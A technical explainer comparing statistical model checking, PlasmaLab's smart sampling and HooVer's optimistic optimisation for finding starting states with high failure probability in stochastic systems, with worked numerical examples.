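# Finding rare unsafe states in stochastic systems: optimisation-based search compared with statistical model checking

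## The problem: a search over starting states with noisy answers

In a stochastic system, chance partly decides what happens next. Examples include a car that relies on imperfect sensors and a wireless network whose devices wait a random time before resending a lost message. To find out how safe such a system is, engineers often have no better option than to simulate it many times and count the failures. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call a system a black box when its model is unknown or too complex to reason about. They write that black-box testing is often the only feasible kind for large systems.

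How often a simulated system fails depends on the state it starts from. A car may be safe from nearly every combination of speed and distance and still crash often from a few. Two kinds of tools search for these dangerous starting states. Statistical model checkers such as PlasmaLab draw starting states at random and discard those that produce few failures, while black-box optimisers such as HooVer use the results so far to choose where to sample next. Which kind needs fewer simulations depends largely on how the dangerous starting states are distributed among the safe ones.

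### One car following another

Musavi, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Optimization for Statistical Model Checking with Regret Bounds*, describe a very small example of the problem. Two cars drive in one lane, and time advances in steps. The leader moves 1 unit per step. At each step the follower either cruises, covering 2 units, or brakes, covering 1, and chance decides which. While the gap is more than 3 units the follower cruises with probability 0.85. Once the gap is 3 units or less it ought to brake, but with probability 0.15 it cruises anyway. A gap of 1 unit or less counts as a collision. (The pseudocode gives the leader the cruising speed, at which the gap could never close. The text calls it a braking speed, and the example only works on that reading.)

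Because the sensors are inexact, the cars' starting positions are known only as ranges, 20 to 23 for the leader and 0 to 2 for the follower. The model therefore contains two sorts of uncertainty. The follower's lapses have known probabilities, but any pair of starting positions in these ranges is possible and none has a probability attached, so a cautious analysis has to assume the worst pair.

A *run* is one simulated execution of a fixed number of steps from a chosen starting state. The *unsafe set* is the set of states that must not occur, here those with a gap of 1 or less. A run that enters the unsafe set is a hit, and any other run is a miss. The *hitting probability* of a starting state x, written p(x), is the probability that a run from x is a hit.

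For two cars, a short calculation gives p(x) exactly. Over 30 steps (a horizon chosen here for illustration), the hitting probability is about 0.51 from an initial gap of 18.5 and about 0.26 from a gap of 22.5. The *worst-case hitting probability* is the largest value of p(x) over all permitted starting states. Here it is also about 0.51, and every initial gap up to 19 reaches it, which covers one in twelve of the permitted pairs of positions. As Musavi and colleagues point out, given enough time the probability of a collision approaches 1 from every starting state, so a worst case is only informative for a bounded horizon.

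### A simulator returns only hit or miss

Calculating the hitting probability becomes impractical as the model gets larger. It equals one minus the probability that every state along the run is safe, which is an integral over all the ways the run could unfold. With a black box, nobody can even write the integral down, because the transition probabilities are hidden inside the simulator. The later HooVer paper, *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization* (Musavi, Sun and colleagues, 2019), therefore requires only a simulator, the set of starting states and the unsafe set. Each run is recorded as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so a run from x gives a 1 with probability p(x).

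A single run gives little information. A run hits about half the time from the more dangerous of the two gaps above and about a quarter of the time from the safer one, so one hit barely distinguishes them. In optimisation, p is called the *objective function*, the quantity the search tries to maximise, and each run gives only a noisy estimate of it.

Some simulators can supply more than this. If the requirement is a minimum distance, each run can have a *robustness score*, which measures how far the run stayed from violating the requirement and is negative if a violation occurred. Corso and colleagues present the score as a natural guide for *falsification*, the search for any input that makes the system violate its requirement. But the score measures how close one run came to a violation, not how often runs fail, so a lower score need not mean a higher hitting probability.

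### Estimating the probability for one starting state

*Statistical model checking* (SMC) handles the noise by repeating runs. In its simplest form, a tool makes N independent runs from one starting state and reports the proportion of hits as its estimate of p. The user chooses an error ε and a risk δ in advance, and the tool sets N large enough that the estimate differs from p by more than ε with probability at most δ.

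How many runs are enough? Okamoto proved in 1959 that the proportion of hits overshoots the true probability by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2Nε²). The same bound holds for undershooting, so the total risk is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Tool papers often call the formula the Chernoff bound. For an error of 0.01 and a risk of 5%, it requires 18,445 runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and recommends tighter confidence intervals that need fewer runs.

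Cutting the risk from 5% to 1% raises the number of runs only to 26,492, but halving the error to 0.005 with the risk still at 5% quadruples it, to 73,778. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the system, which is the main attraction of the method. A model with billions of states needs no more runs than a model with ten, though each run may take longer. The error ε is absolute, so an estimate good to within 0.01 is useful when the true probability is 0.3 but useless when it is one in a million.

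Often the user needs to know only whether the hitting probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.1. SMC tools commonly test this with Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, which has no fixed number of runs. The user sets two values on either side of the threshold, say p₀ = 0.09 and p₁ = 0.11, and the tool keeps a running tally. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) describes this tally as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Each hit raises it by ln(p₁/p₀), about 0.20 here, and each miss lowers it by about 0.02. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test stops when the tally passes +2.94 (the probability is high) or −2.94 (it is low). The test stops after 133 runs if the system never fails and after 15 if it always fails, but it can take thousands of runs if the true probability is close to the threshold. If the true probability lies between p₀ and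 p₁, in the indifference region, either verdict counts as acceptable.

### Open choices add a search

Both procedures assume that the runs are independent and that p is the same for each. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, give a "big warning" that the technique fails for models that combine chance with choices the model leaves open. The starting positions of the two cars are such a choice. A tool that estimates p from a gap of 22.5 will get about 0.26 with high confidence, but that estimate does not apply to a gap of 18.5.

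The open choices can also come later in a run. D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a computer virus spreading through a network. If the virus moves to a neighbouring machine at random, the probability that it reaches a given target is a single number that plain SMC can estimate. If the virus can pick its next victim, the probability depends on how it picks and may range from very small to nearly 1. A *scheduler* is a rule that settles every such choice, so fixing a scheduler makes the probability well defined again. A starting state is the simplest kind of scheduler, with a single choice made before the first step. More elaborate schedulers choose an action based on the current state or on everything that has happened so far, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the run.

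Some tools avoid this difficulty without any notice to the user. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) reports that many SMC tools settle open choices uniformly at random by default. The result is a valid estimate of an average. That average is the right quantity when there is good reason to believe that starting states occur with known frequencies, but it can completely hide a small region of dangerous ones.

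The other obvious remedy is to test every candidate separately. Musavi and colleagues compared HooVer with other tools on a version of the driving models that had 4,096 starting states. Testing them all at 18,445 runs each would take about 76 million runs. The full total would be a little higher, because a few of the thousands of estimates will be badly wrong by chance, so each one needs a stricter risk limit. Budde and colleagues mention in a footnote that their tool, MODES, does not accept models with several starting states. They write that it would need a separate analysis from each, which would defeat the scalability that makes SMC worth using. With continuous positions, there is no finite list of starting states to test.

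The remaining option is to use a limited *sampling budget*, the total number of runs, on a few well-chosen candidates. Finding and measuring a starting state with a high hitting probability shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but failing to find one proves much less. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues note that when schedulers are sampled at random, the search may always have missed the best one, and only knowledge of the model's internals could rule that out.

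### Two kinds of rarity

The phrase "rare failure" covers two situations that call for different tools. The smart-sampling paper of 2014 distinguishes cases where good schedulers are rare from cases where the event is rare even under a good scheduler. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose that one starting state in 1,500 is dangerous, and that a run from a dangerous state has a 30% chance of reaching an unsafe state. Ten runs from a dangerous state will then reach an unsafe state at least once 97% of the time, so the main difficulty is finding a dangerous state, not recognising it. The usual measure of this difficulty is the *near-optimal share*, the fraction of all starting states whose probability of reaching an unsafe state is within a chosen margin of the maximum.

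Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, study a realistic case in which a follower must brake behind a leader. They start from a set of states calculated to be safe if the follower can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulate a follower that can brake at only 3. Each starting state either leads to a collision or does not. The collisions come from a region near the edge of the set, so most runs are wasted if they are spread evenly over the whole set.

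Suppose instead that a run from any starting state has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. A million runs would then yield one failure on average and quite possibly none. By Okamoto's formula, estimating this probability to within half its value, with a 5% risk of error, would take about 7 trillion runs. Searching over starting states cannot help, so the remedy has to act on the chance events inside each run.

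When the two difficulties occur together, their effects multiply. If a fraction g of the starting states is dangerous and a run from each of them hits with probability q, then runs from random starting states produce a hit from a dangerous state once in 1/(g × q) runs on average.

### Sharp and smooth peaks

A made-up function shows the first difficulty in isolation. In the HooVer paper Musavi and colleagues skip the simulator and write the hitting probability down directly. The starting states are the points of a square with sides of length 1, and

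p(x) = 0.3 · exp(−r²/s),

where r is the distance from the centre. The maximum is always 0.3, at the centre. The number s sets the width of the peak, and their test functions run from s = 0.1 down to s = 0.0003. A large s makes the objective *smooth*: it rises gradually over a wide region. A small s makes it *sharp*, high only in a very small region and nearly flat elsewhere.

The table compares the two extremes. Its figures are calculated here from the formula and are not results from the paper. The hitting probability is at least 0.15, half its maximum, within the disc r² ≤ s × ln 2, which has area π × s × ln 2. The average number of hits per run is the average of p over the square.

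| | s = 0.1 (smooth) | s = 0.0003 (sharp) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the disc where p is at least 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.014 |
| Share of the square inside that disc | about 1 in 5 | about 1 in 1,500 |
| Average hits per run, starting points drawn uniformly | about 1 in 11 | about 1 in 3,500 |
| Hitting probability at a distance of 0.1 from the centre | 0.27 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The last row matters most for any method that learns from its earlier runs. On the smooth function, even a run from a corner of the square has a 1 in 500 chance of a hit, and hits become steadily more frequent towards the centre, so early results show where to search next. On the sharp function, a starting point a tenth of a side from the centre looks as safe as a corner, so early results give no guidance until a run starts within a few hundredths of a side of the peak. If a tool uses 18,445 runs, enough to estimate the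 chance of a hit from one starting state to within 0.01, and spreads their starting points evenly over the square, it can expect about 1,650 hits on the smooth function and about five on the sharp one.

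## How PlasmaLab searches: smart sampling

PlasmaLab, developed at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, analyses Markov decision processes (MDPs), models in which chance events alternate with open choices. It randomly draws schedulers, which are rules for settling those choices, and simulates each one a few times. It then uses the remaining runs on the schedulers that reached an unsafe state. This only works if drawing, storing and rerunning a scheduler takes little time and memory, even when it has to settle choices in billions of situations.

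### A scheduler stored as one integer

*Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) represents a scheduler as a rule that generates each choice when a run needs it, instead of a table that stores one choice for every situation. For the virus spreading through a network, the table would need a row for every combination of infected machines, or for every sequence of combinations if the virus also took the past into account.

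The rule uses a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a random-looking sequence that is always the same for that seed. If one generator determines both the chance events and the open choices, a new seed changes both, so the same scheduler can't be run again with different chance events. Using two generators, with a fixed seed for the choices and a fresh seed for chance in each run, keeps the scheduler the same, but its third choice is then the same in every run, whatever state the run has reached. A virus would, for example, always pick the second neighbour on its third move, and the sample would never include schedulers that react to the current state.

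Legay and colleagues solved this by computing a seed for each choice. They represent a scheduler as an integer σ. Before each open choice, the simulator combines σ with the list of states visited so far in the run and passes the result to a *hash function*, which scrambles an input of any length into a number of limited size and always gives the same number for the same input. That number seeds the random number generator that makes the choice, while a separate generator determines the chance outcomes. Scheduler σ therefore makes the same choice whenever the same history recurs, and can choose differently after a different history.

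The simulator doesn't have to keep the history in memory. It starts with h = σ, and for each new value v, stored in b bits, it updates

h ← (h × 2^b + v) mod m,

where m is a large prime number. Each step needs only the current state and the latest value of h, so memory use stays constant however long the run or large the model. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2014), in *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, put the number of schedulers that a typical implementation can express at around 10¹⁹. Many models have more schedulers than that, so some have no integer at all. In practice a search draws so few of the available integers that this hardly matters.

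A good hash function sends similar inputs to very different outputs, so schedulers 1,000 and 1,001 make unrelated choices, and a high count of hits for one integer doesn't help in choosing which others to try. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, call such identifiers "opaque". When the starting state is the only open choice, each integer stands for one random starting state. Two cars that start 20.1 units apart will probably behave much like two cars that start 20.2 units apart, but smart sampling cannot use this because it ignores how close candidates are to each other.

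### Many schedulers or many runs each

The simplest use of these integers is to draw M schedulers and estimate the hitting probability of each with plain SMC. Each estimate then needs a stricter risk limit because, as Legay and colleagues point out in the 2013 paper, the highest estimate otherwise tends towards 1 as M grows, whatever the true values are. Their correction replaces the risk δ with 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M) for each scheduler. The number of runs per scheduler rises slowly with M. With an error of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, one scheduler needs 26,492 runs, and 5,000 schedulers need 69,053 each. But the total is then 345 million runs, nearly all of them used on schedulers that a few runs would have ruled out.

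Smart sampling, which D'Argenio and colleagues introduced, starts from a more modest aim: to draw at least one good scheduler and see it produce at least one hit. Call the nearly optimal schedulers *good*. Let p_g be their share of all schedulers (the near-optimal share) and p_h their average hitting probability. If the tool draws M schedulers, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − p_g)^M. If it gives a good scheduler N runs, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p_h)^N. Multiplying them gives

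(1 − (1 − p_g)^M) × (1 − (1 − p_h)^N).

With a fixed budget B = N × M, more runs per scheduler (N) mean fewer schedulers (M). At N = 1/p_h, a good scheduler produces one hit on average and at least one hit with a probability of about 63%, or somewhat more if p_h is large. Doubling N raises that probability to about 86% but halves the number of schedulers. If good schedulers are rare, this nearly halves the chance of drawing one, so the product of the two probabilities falls. The product is highest at an even smaller N when good schedulers are very scarce, and at a larger N when they are plentiful. D'Argenio and colleagues chose N = 1/p_h, rounded up, which they found to be near the best split in all but extreme cases.

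The formula also slightly underestimates the chance of a hit, because it treats a draw with ten good schedulers the same as a draw with one, although each of the ten has its own runs.

### The three stages

Nobody knows p_g or p_h in advance, so *smart estimation*, the version that estimates the maximum hitting probability, uses its first runs to make a rough guess. The user sets an error ε, a risk δ and a budget of B runs per round, and a complete search takes several rounds. B must be at least the number of runs that plain SMC needs for one candidate, so that the tool can measure a single remaining candidate to the requested accuracy.

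1. *Scouting.* The tool draws about √B schedulers and gives each about √B runs. The highest proportion of hits becomes the first estimate, p̂.
2. *Main draw.* It draws a new set of p̂ × B schedulers, gives each 1/p̂ runs, and keeps every scheduler with at least one hit. The scouting candidates play no further part, not even the best of them.
3. *Halving.* It resets the counts, divides B runs equally among the survivors, ranks them by hits and drops the worse half. It repeats this until each remaining candidate has had enough runs to meet the error and risk limits.

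Each halving round leaves fewer candidates and uses more runs for each, so the strongest candidates get the most precise estimates.

### A sharp peak with 100,000 runs per round

One example is the sharpest test function from Musavi and colleagues. Its half-height disc covers only about 1 in 1,500 points of the square. Suppose each round has a budget of 100,000 runs, and ε and δ are both 0.01. The figures below were calculated for this report from the formulas, and the later rows show a typical outcome.

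| Round | Starting points | Runs from each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | 317 | 317 | 100,489 |
| Main draw, if p̂ = 0.05 | 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 |
| First halving round | about 11 | about 9,100 | 100,000 |
| Second halving round | 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Third halving round | 2 | about 26,500 | 53,000 |

Scouting places 317 points in the square, and on average only 0.2 of them fall inside the half-height disc, so it will probably underestimate the maximum. A first estimate of 0.05 would be slightly lucky, because the chance that any of the points has a true hitting probability of 0.05 or more is about 41%.

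Even this poor estimate is useful. Based on it, the tool simulates 20 runs from each of 5,000 points. About three of these points should lie inside the disc. Only about 11 of the 5,000 will produce a hit, so the tool has discarded nearly all of them after two rounds. The whole search takes about 450,000 runs, whereas measuring all 5,000 points to the same accuracy would take 345 million.

The best of 5,000 random points typically has a hitting probability of about 0.26, which the halving rounds then estimate to within 0.01. The true maximum over the whole square is 0.3, which lies outside that margin because the confidence bound covers only the candidates drawn.

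The underestimate also means that the main draw tries fewer points. If scouting had returned the true value of 0.3, the main draw would have used 4 runs from each of 30,000 points, and about 20 of those points would have been inside the disc. PlasmaLab's "Max budget" setting partly compensates for this. According to the tool's user documentation, Inria's *Probability estimation for MDPs*, it gives the main draw a larger budget than the other rounds.

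### When scouting finds nothing

If no scouting run produces a hit, p̂ is zero and the number of runs for the main draw, 1/p̂, is undefined. The published pseudocode for smart estimation does not handle this case. D'Argenio and colleagues' simpler procedure, which gives every scheduler the same number of runs, handles it by reporting that it found no scheduler satisfying the property.

For the sharp peak, scouting may produce no hits at all. A point far from the centre almost never produces a hit however many runs it gets, and on average only about 1.5 of the 317 scouting points will produce any. The chance that none does is about 21%, so roughly one search in five would stall at the start. This happens because the runs are concentrated on a few points. If each of the 100,489 runs had its own starting point, they would produce about 28 hits on average and almost never zero. But scouting is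 meant to estimate p̂, which is impossible with one run per point.

A scouting round with almost no hits is little better than one with none. If the best scouting point has one hit in 317 runs, the formula gives 317 runs to each of 316 points, the same allocation as in the scouting round.

The larger main draw doesn't help here, because the search ends before reaching it. The user has to raise the budget for every round. At a million runs per round, scouting uses 1,000 points with 1,000 runs each, and the chance of no hits falls to about 1 in 380.

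### Testing against a threshold

Often the question is only whether any scheduler has a hitting probability above some threshold θ, such as 0.1. *Smart hypothesis testing* answers this without a scouting round, so the stall in scouting cannot occur. The tool needs to find schedulers above θ, so it uses θ in place of p̂ and gives 1/θ runs to each of θ × B schedulers. For the sharp peak with θ = 0.1 and 100,000 runs, it makes 10 runs from each of 10,000 points, of which about 10 should have a hitting probability above 0.1.

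The tool then halves the candidates as before, but applies Wald's sequential test as runs finish. It tests each candidate separately, with stricter error limits to allow for the number of candidates, and also tests all the runs together. The pooled test works because an average above θ implies that at least one candidate is above θ. The search stops as soon as either test confirms that the threshold is exceeded. If the best candidate is below θ, the tool rejects the hypothesis. If only one candidate is left and the test has not given a result, the search is inconclusive. D'Argenio and colleagues suggest starting with about 1,000 runs per round and raising the budget tenfold after an inconclusive result.

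A positive answer comes with a scheduler that the user can rerun and examine. A rejection covers only the sampled schedulers, and Inria's documentation warns that it doesn't rule out a scheduler that would have passed.

### What random drawing cannot do

D'Argenio and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the number of attempts needed to find a good scheduler depends almost entirely on the share of schedulers that are near-optimal. The size of the model and the total number of schedulers don't matter. They argue that this makes sampling much better than testing schedulers in order. If half of all schedulers are good but they are all in the second half of the list, testing in order means going through the whole first half, whereas random sampling takes two attempts on average. With a near-optimal share of 1 in 1,500, sampling takes about 1,500 attempts, and if the peak covered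 a tenth of its current area, it would take about 15,000.

Smart sampling also never improves on the best scheduler it draws. To study convergence, D'Argenio and colleagues simulated a made-up population of schedulers, using a million runs per round. The maximum hitting probability was about 0.2, and schedulers became exponentially rarer towards that maximum. The best scheduler found improved sharply between scouting and the main draw, then stayed the same through five halving rounds, because halving only sorts the candidates already drawn. The estimates were still good in this case, but on a self-stabilising network algorithm from the literature they differed from the true values by more than the stated error. D'Argenio and colleagues proposed building schedulers up piece by piece as a future remedy.

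Restricting the class of schedulers the tool samples from can also help. D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues (2017), in *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata*, note that a restricted class, such as schedulers that cannot see exact timings, may exclude the best scheduler but contain a larger share of nearly optimal ones, so it can give a better result when the sampling budget is limited. Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024), in *Digging for Decision Trees*, consider it infeasible to find a truly optimal strategy by experiment in any sensible model, and treat strategy sampling as a best-effort way to get near one.

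### Repairs and extensions in 2025

In a doctoral thesis at UCLouvain, *Improvements in Statistical Model Checking*, Parmentier (2025) found faults in the halving stage. Parmentier varied the *reduction factor*, which sets how many candidates each round eliminates, on two protocol models with 15,000 runs per round. Accuracy collapsed at particular values of the factor and recovered at others, when it should have declined gradually as each round eliminated more candidates.

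Parmentier traced the collapses to the stopping rule. The search ends as soon as the remaining candidates have had the minimum number of runs, even if there are many different ones. Their estimates then only just meet the error limit and are too rough to rank the candidates reliably, so the output varies a lot between searches. Removing the early stop altogether gave the best results most consistently.

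The other fault is sensitivity to noise. If every point in the square had an extra 1% chance of a hit, about 900 of the 5,000 points would survive the main draw instead of 11, leaving only about 110 runs for each in the next round. Parmentier found that when each scheduler gets little more than one run at the start, the first cut is close to random and often discards the best candidates. Parmentier tests several countermeasures in the thesis, including a larger budget for the first step and new random schedulers added partway through.

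The 2025 multi-objective paper extends the method to several goals at once. A satellite operator, for instance, may want to maximise useful work without draining the battery. The answer to such a problem is a *Pareto front*, the set of trade-offs in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. The tool, MODES, represents each scheduler by a 32-bit integer and measures it on all goals using the same runs. The paper compares three ways to spend a fixed budget:

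- halve or otherwise thin out an initial set, as in smart sampling, but judge candidates on all goals together
- do the same, but replace the discarded schedulers with new random draws
- combine the goals into a weighted sum, search for the best scheduler, and repeat with different weights

After the search, MODES measures the chosen schedulers again with new runs. Otherwise, schedulers chosen because of lucky runs would look better than they are.

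The researchers tested these variants on 40 benchmark problems. Replacing discarded schedulers produced the best result on 28 of the 37 problems with a clear winner. Starting with 3,333 schedulers at 30 runs each usually beat starting with 100 schedulers at 1,000 runs each. This is consistent with the main draw, which gives each scheduler just enough runs to show whether it is promising.

On problems with up to an estimated 2.7 billion states, some searches finished in seconds where exhaustive tools had not finished after an hour. The computed trade-offs were within a few per cent of the true ones on small versions of a treasure-hunting problem, but they were off by a factor of more than 40 on the largest version of a problem about carrying breakable bottles. Results also depended on the random seed used to draw schedulers. The researchers ran each experiment with three seeds, and on one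 racetrack model changing only the seed produced clearly different trade-off curves.

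## How HooVer searches: splitting the most promising region

Smart sampling treats each starting state as unrelated to its neighbours, whereas HooVer, developed at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, assumes that states close to the most dangerous one are nearly as dangerous. HooVer uses a method from the mathematics of gambling. It divides the set of starting states into regions, estimates how high the hitting probability could be in each, and keeps dividing the region where it could be highest.

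### Slot machines and upper confidence bounds

In the *multi-armed bandit problem*, a gambler has a limited number of plays on several slot machines, each with a different and unknown average payout. Playing the machine that has paid best so far (*exploitation*) brings in money now, but playing the others (*exploration*) may reveal a better machine (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, *X-Armed Bandits*, 2010).

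The *upper confidence bound* rule settles this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. Before each play, the gambler calculates for every machine

average payout so far + √(2 ln n / T),

where n is the total number of plays so far and T is the number on that machine, and then plays the machine with the highest result. Suppose machine A has paid out on 40 of 100 plays and machine B on 3 of 10. A scores 0.40 + 0.31 = 0.71 and B scores 0.30 + 0.97 = 1.27, so the gambler plays B, although its average is lower. If B goes on paying out 30% of the time, its bonus shrinks, and after about 50 more plays the rule switches back to A. The bonus of a neglected machine also grows slowly as n rises, so the gambler never abandons a machine for good.

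Finding a dangerous starting state is a bandit problem in which each starting state is a machine and each hit on an unsafe state is a payout. A continuous range of positions contains infinitely many machines, so the gambler can't try them all. Bubeck and colleagues point out that without any assumption about the payouts, no strategy can do well on every such problem. They assume that the average payout doesn't drop suddenly around its maximum.

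A gambler wants a high total payout, whereas a safety engineer cares only about the starting state that the search returns. Bubeck and colleagues note that results for the first goal also apply to the second, because if the search returns one of its past plays at random, the expected shortfall of that play from the maximum is no larger than the average shortfall over all the plays.

### A tree of regions

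Bubeck and colleagues' *hierarchical optimistic optimisation* (HOO) algorithm applies the upper confidence bound rule to regions instead of single points. It arranges the regions in a binary tree. The root is the whole set of starting states, and each region's children are its two halves. With several dimensions, one simple scheme halves each region along its longest side.

Each region has an optimistic estimate, B, of the highest hitting probability anywhere inside it. For a region with no runs yet, B is infinite. One round of the search has four steps:

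1. Start at the root and move to the child with the higher B, choosing arbitrarily if they are equal. Repeat until the path reaches a region that has had no runs.
2. Pick a point in that region, such as its centre, and simulate from there.
3. Add the results to the averages of all the regions along the path, since the point lies in each of them.
4. Recalculate the estimates, working from the smallest regions up to the root.

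As a result, the tree grows deep where the hitting probability seems high and stays shallow elsewhere. Bubeck and colleagues show this on a wavy function over the interval from 0 to 1. After 10,000 rounds, the tree has many small regions around the function's highest points and a few large ones in the rest of the interval.

### The update in HOO-MB

HooVer uses a variant that Musavi and colleagues call HOO-MB, where MB stands for mini-batches. The original HOO makes one run per round, and HOO-MB makes a batch of b runs from the same point. After each batch it calculates a first upper estimate for every region in the tree:

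U = f̂ + √(2σ² ln m / (b t)) + ν ρ^h

- f̂ is the proportion of hits among all runs made so far inside the region.
- m is the number of batches made so far in the whole search.
- b is the batch size.
- t is the number of those batches that fell inside the region, so b × t is its number of runs.
- σ measures how noisy a single result is. HooVer sets it to 0.5, which is large enough for any result that is either 0 or 1.
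- h is the region's depth in the tree. The root has depth 0 and its two halves have depth 1.
- ν (a positive number) and ρ (between 0 and 1) are the *smoothness parameters*. They express how much the hitting probability may vary within a region, and the allowance ν ρ^h shrinks at every level.

The middle term allows for sampling error in the runs. The last term is needed because the region could contain a starting state with a much higher hitting probability than the ones tried, and U has to stay above that probability too.

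With σ = 0.5, Okamoto's bound implies that, for a region with a given number of runs, the chance of bad luck lowering the average by more than the noise term is at most 1/m. The original HOO uses a noise term twice as wide, which reduces this chance to at most 1/n⁴ after n runs. HooVer therefore explores less but is more likely to underestimate a region.

The algorithm then tightens the estimate:

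B = min(U, the larger of the two children's B values)

The highest point of a region must lie in one of its halves, so the larger of the two children's B values is also a valid upper estimate for the parent. The algorithm can therefore use the smaller of that value and the parent's own U. If either child has had no runs, its B is infinite and the parent keeps its own U.

### Five splits of an interval

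Suppose the starting state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the hitting probability is

p(x) = 0.8 − |x − 0.7|.

The probability of a hit is highest at x = 0.7, where it equals 0.8, and falls by 0.1 for every 0.1 of distance from there. Within a region, it varies by at most the region's width, which halves at each level, so ν = 1 and ρ = 0.5 fit exactly. The batch size is 100, and each batch starts from the centre of its region. To keep the example simple, each batch produces the expected number of hits, rounded to a whole number.

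The first batch starts from x = 0.25, the centre of the left half, and produces 35 hits. The right half still has an infinite B, so the second batch starts from x = 0.75 and produces 75 hits. With m = 2 the noise term is 0.06, and the smoothness allowance at depth 1 is 0.5. B is therefore 0.35 + 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.91 for the left half and 0.75 + 0.06 + 0.50 = 1.31 for the right half. B can exceed 1, unlike a probability, because the search uses it only to rank the regions. The right half has the higher B, so the search splits it next.

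| Split | Region | Hits, left piece | Hits, right piece | B, left piece | B, right piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 35 | 75 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 72 | 62 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 66 | 79 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 76 | 78 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.75 to 1 | 69 | 56 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

After the second split, the right half has had three batches with an average of 0.70, and its own U is 1.24. But its two pieces have estimates of only 1.05 and 0.95, so its B tightens to 1.05.

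The third and fourth splits narrow the search to the area around the true maximum. The estimates for the two smallest regions have now fallen to 0.92 and 0.94, because their smoothness allowance is only about 0.06. The fifth split therefore divides the region from 0.75 to 1, which has had only one batch, at the second split, and now has the highest estimate, 0.97. That split lowers the region's estimate and leaves the left half of the interval with the highest one, at 0.96, so the eleventh batch would go there. The left half produced only 35 hits, but a single batch can't rule out a much worse starting state somewhere in half of the interval.

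If the budget ran out after these ten batches, HOO-MB would return the region with the higher B at the deepest level of the tree. This region, from 0.6875 to 0.75, contains the maximum. Its centre has a hitting probability of 0.78, so the *regret*, the gap between the true maximum and the value at the returned point, is about 0.02. Without the restriction to the deepest level, the search would return the left half, whose estimate is high only because it has had so few runs.

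The example also works because every batch produces hits. If none did, every average would be zero and the regions would differ only in their allowances. Larger regions have larger allowances, so the search would split all the regions of one size before moving to the next. It would be testing an evenly spaced grid, with no more guidance than random sampling, until some batch produced a hit.

### What the batch size trades

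Each round adds one region to the tree. The original HOO makes one run per round, so it stores as many regions as it makes runs. It also recalculates every stored estimate in every round, because the noise term depends on the total number of rounds. A search of a million runs would need about 500 billion recalculations. With 100 runs per round, the same search builds a tree of 10,000 regions and needs about 50 million recalculations.

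Larger batches mean that the search visits fewer points, such as 10,000 with 100 runs each instead of up to a million with one run each. They do not make a region's average more precise for a given number of runs, since the noise term depends only on b × t. They can also waste runs on poor regions. In the example, ten runs from each half would usually have been enough to show that the left half was worse. Musavi and colleagues' regret bound also weakens as b grows.

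Bubeck and colleagues had already proposed a different way to reduce the computing time. If the number of runs is known in advance, the noise term can use that total instead of the running count, so only the regions on the current path need updating. They also stop splitting at a maximum depth, which is 10 for a million runs with ν = 1 and ρ = 0.5. At that depth, the smoothness allowance has fallen to about 0.001. This version still stores a number of regions proportional to the number of runs.

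### Four searches and a fresh estimate

The user of HOO has to choose ν and ρ, but the right values depend on the unknown function that HOO is maximising. If ρ is too large, the allowances shrink slowly and the search uses many runs on regions that it could have ruled out. If ρ is too small, the search can rule out the region that contains the maximum.

HooVer deals with this by running four HOO-MB searches, each with a quarter of the budget, ν = 1 and its own value of ρ. Search i uses ρ_max, the largest value, raised to the power 4/(5 − i). According to the Reliable Autonomy Research Group's *HooVer* user guide, ρ_max defaults to 0.6, which gives values of 0.6, 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13. The first search is cautious, and the last samples almost only where the results have been best so far.

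The value of ρ makes a large difference even in the one-dimensional example. With ρ = 0.5, the search returned to the left half after ten batches. With ρ = 0.13, the left half's estimate at that point would be 0.59, and the search would not return until the noise term had grown enough to close the gap to 0.8, which would take roughly 800 million batches. This delay would do no harm for this function, but the search would have missed a narrow, higher peak in the left half if it lay away from the centre of that half.

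ρ needs to be larger in higher dimensions, because halving one side of a region leaves the others unchanged. Bubeck and colleagues give ρ = 2^(−a/D), where D is the number of dimensions and a describes how the function falls off around its maximum (a = 1 for a straight slope, a = 2 for a rounded peak). For a rounded peak, ρ is 0.5 in two dimensions but 0.84 in eight, the largest number of uncertain starting values in Musavi and colleagues' driving models. HooVer's default of 0.6 is therefore too small to guarantee a valid upper estimate in eight dimensions. Musavi and colleagues nevertheless report that their results are not sensitive to ρ_max.

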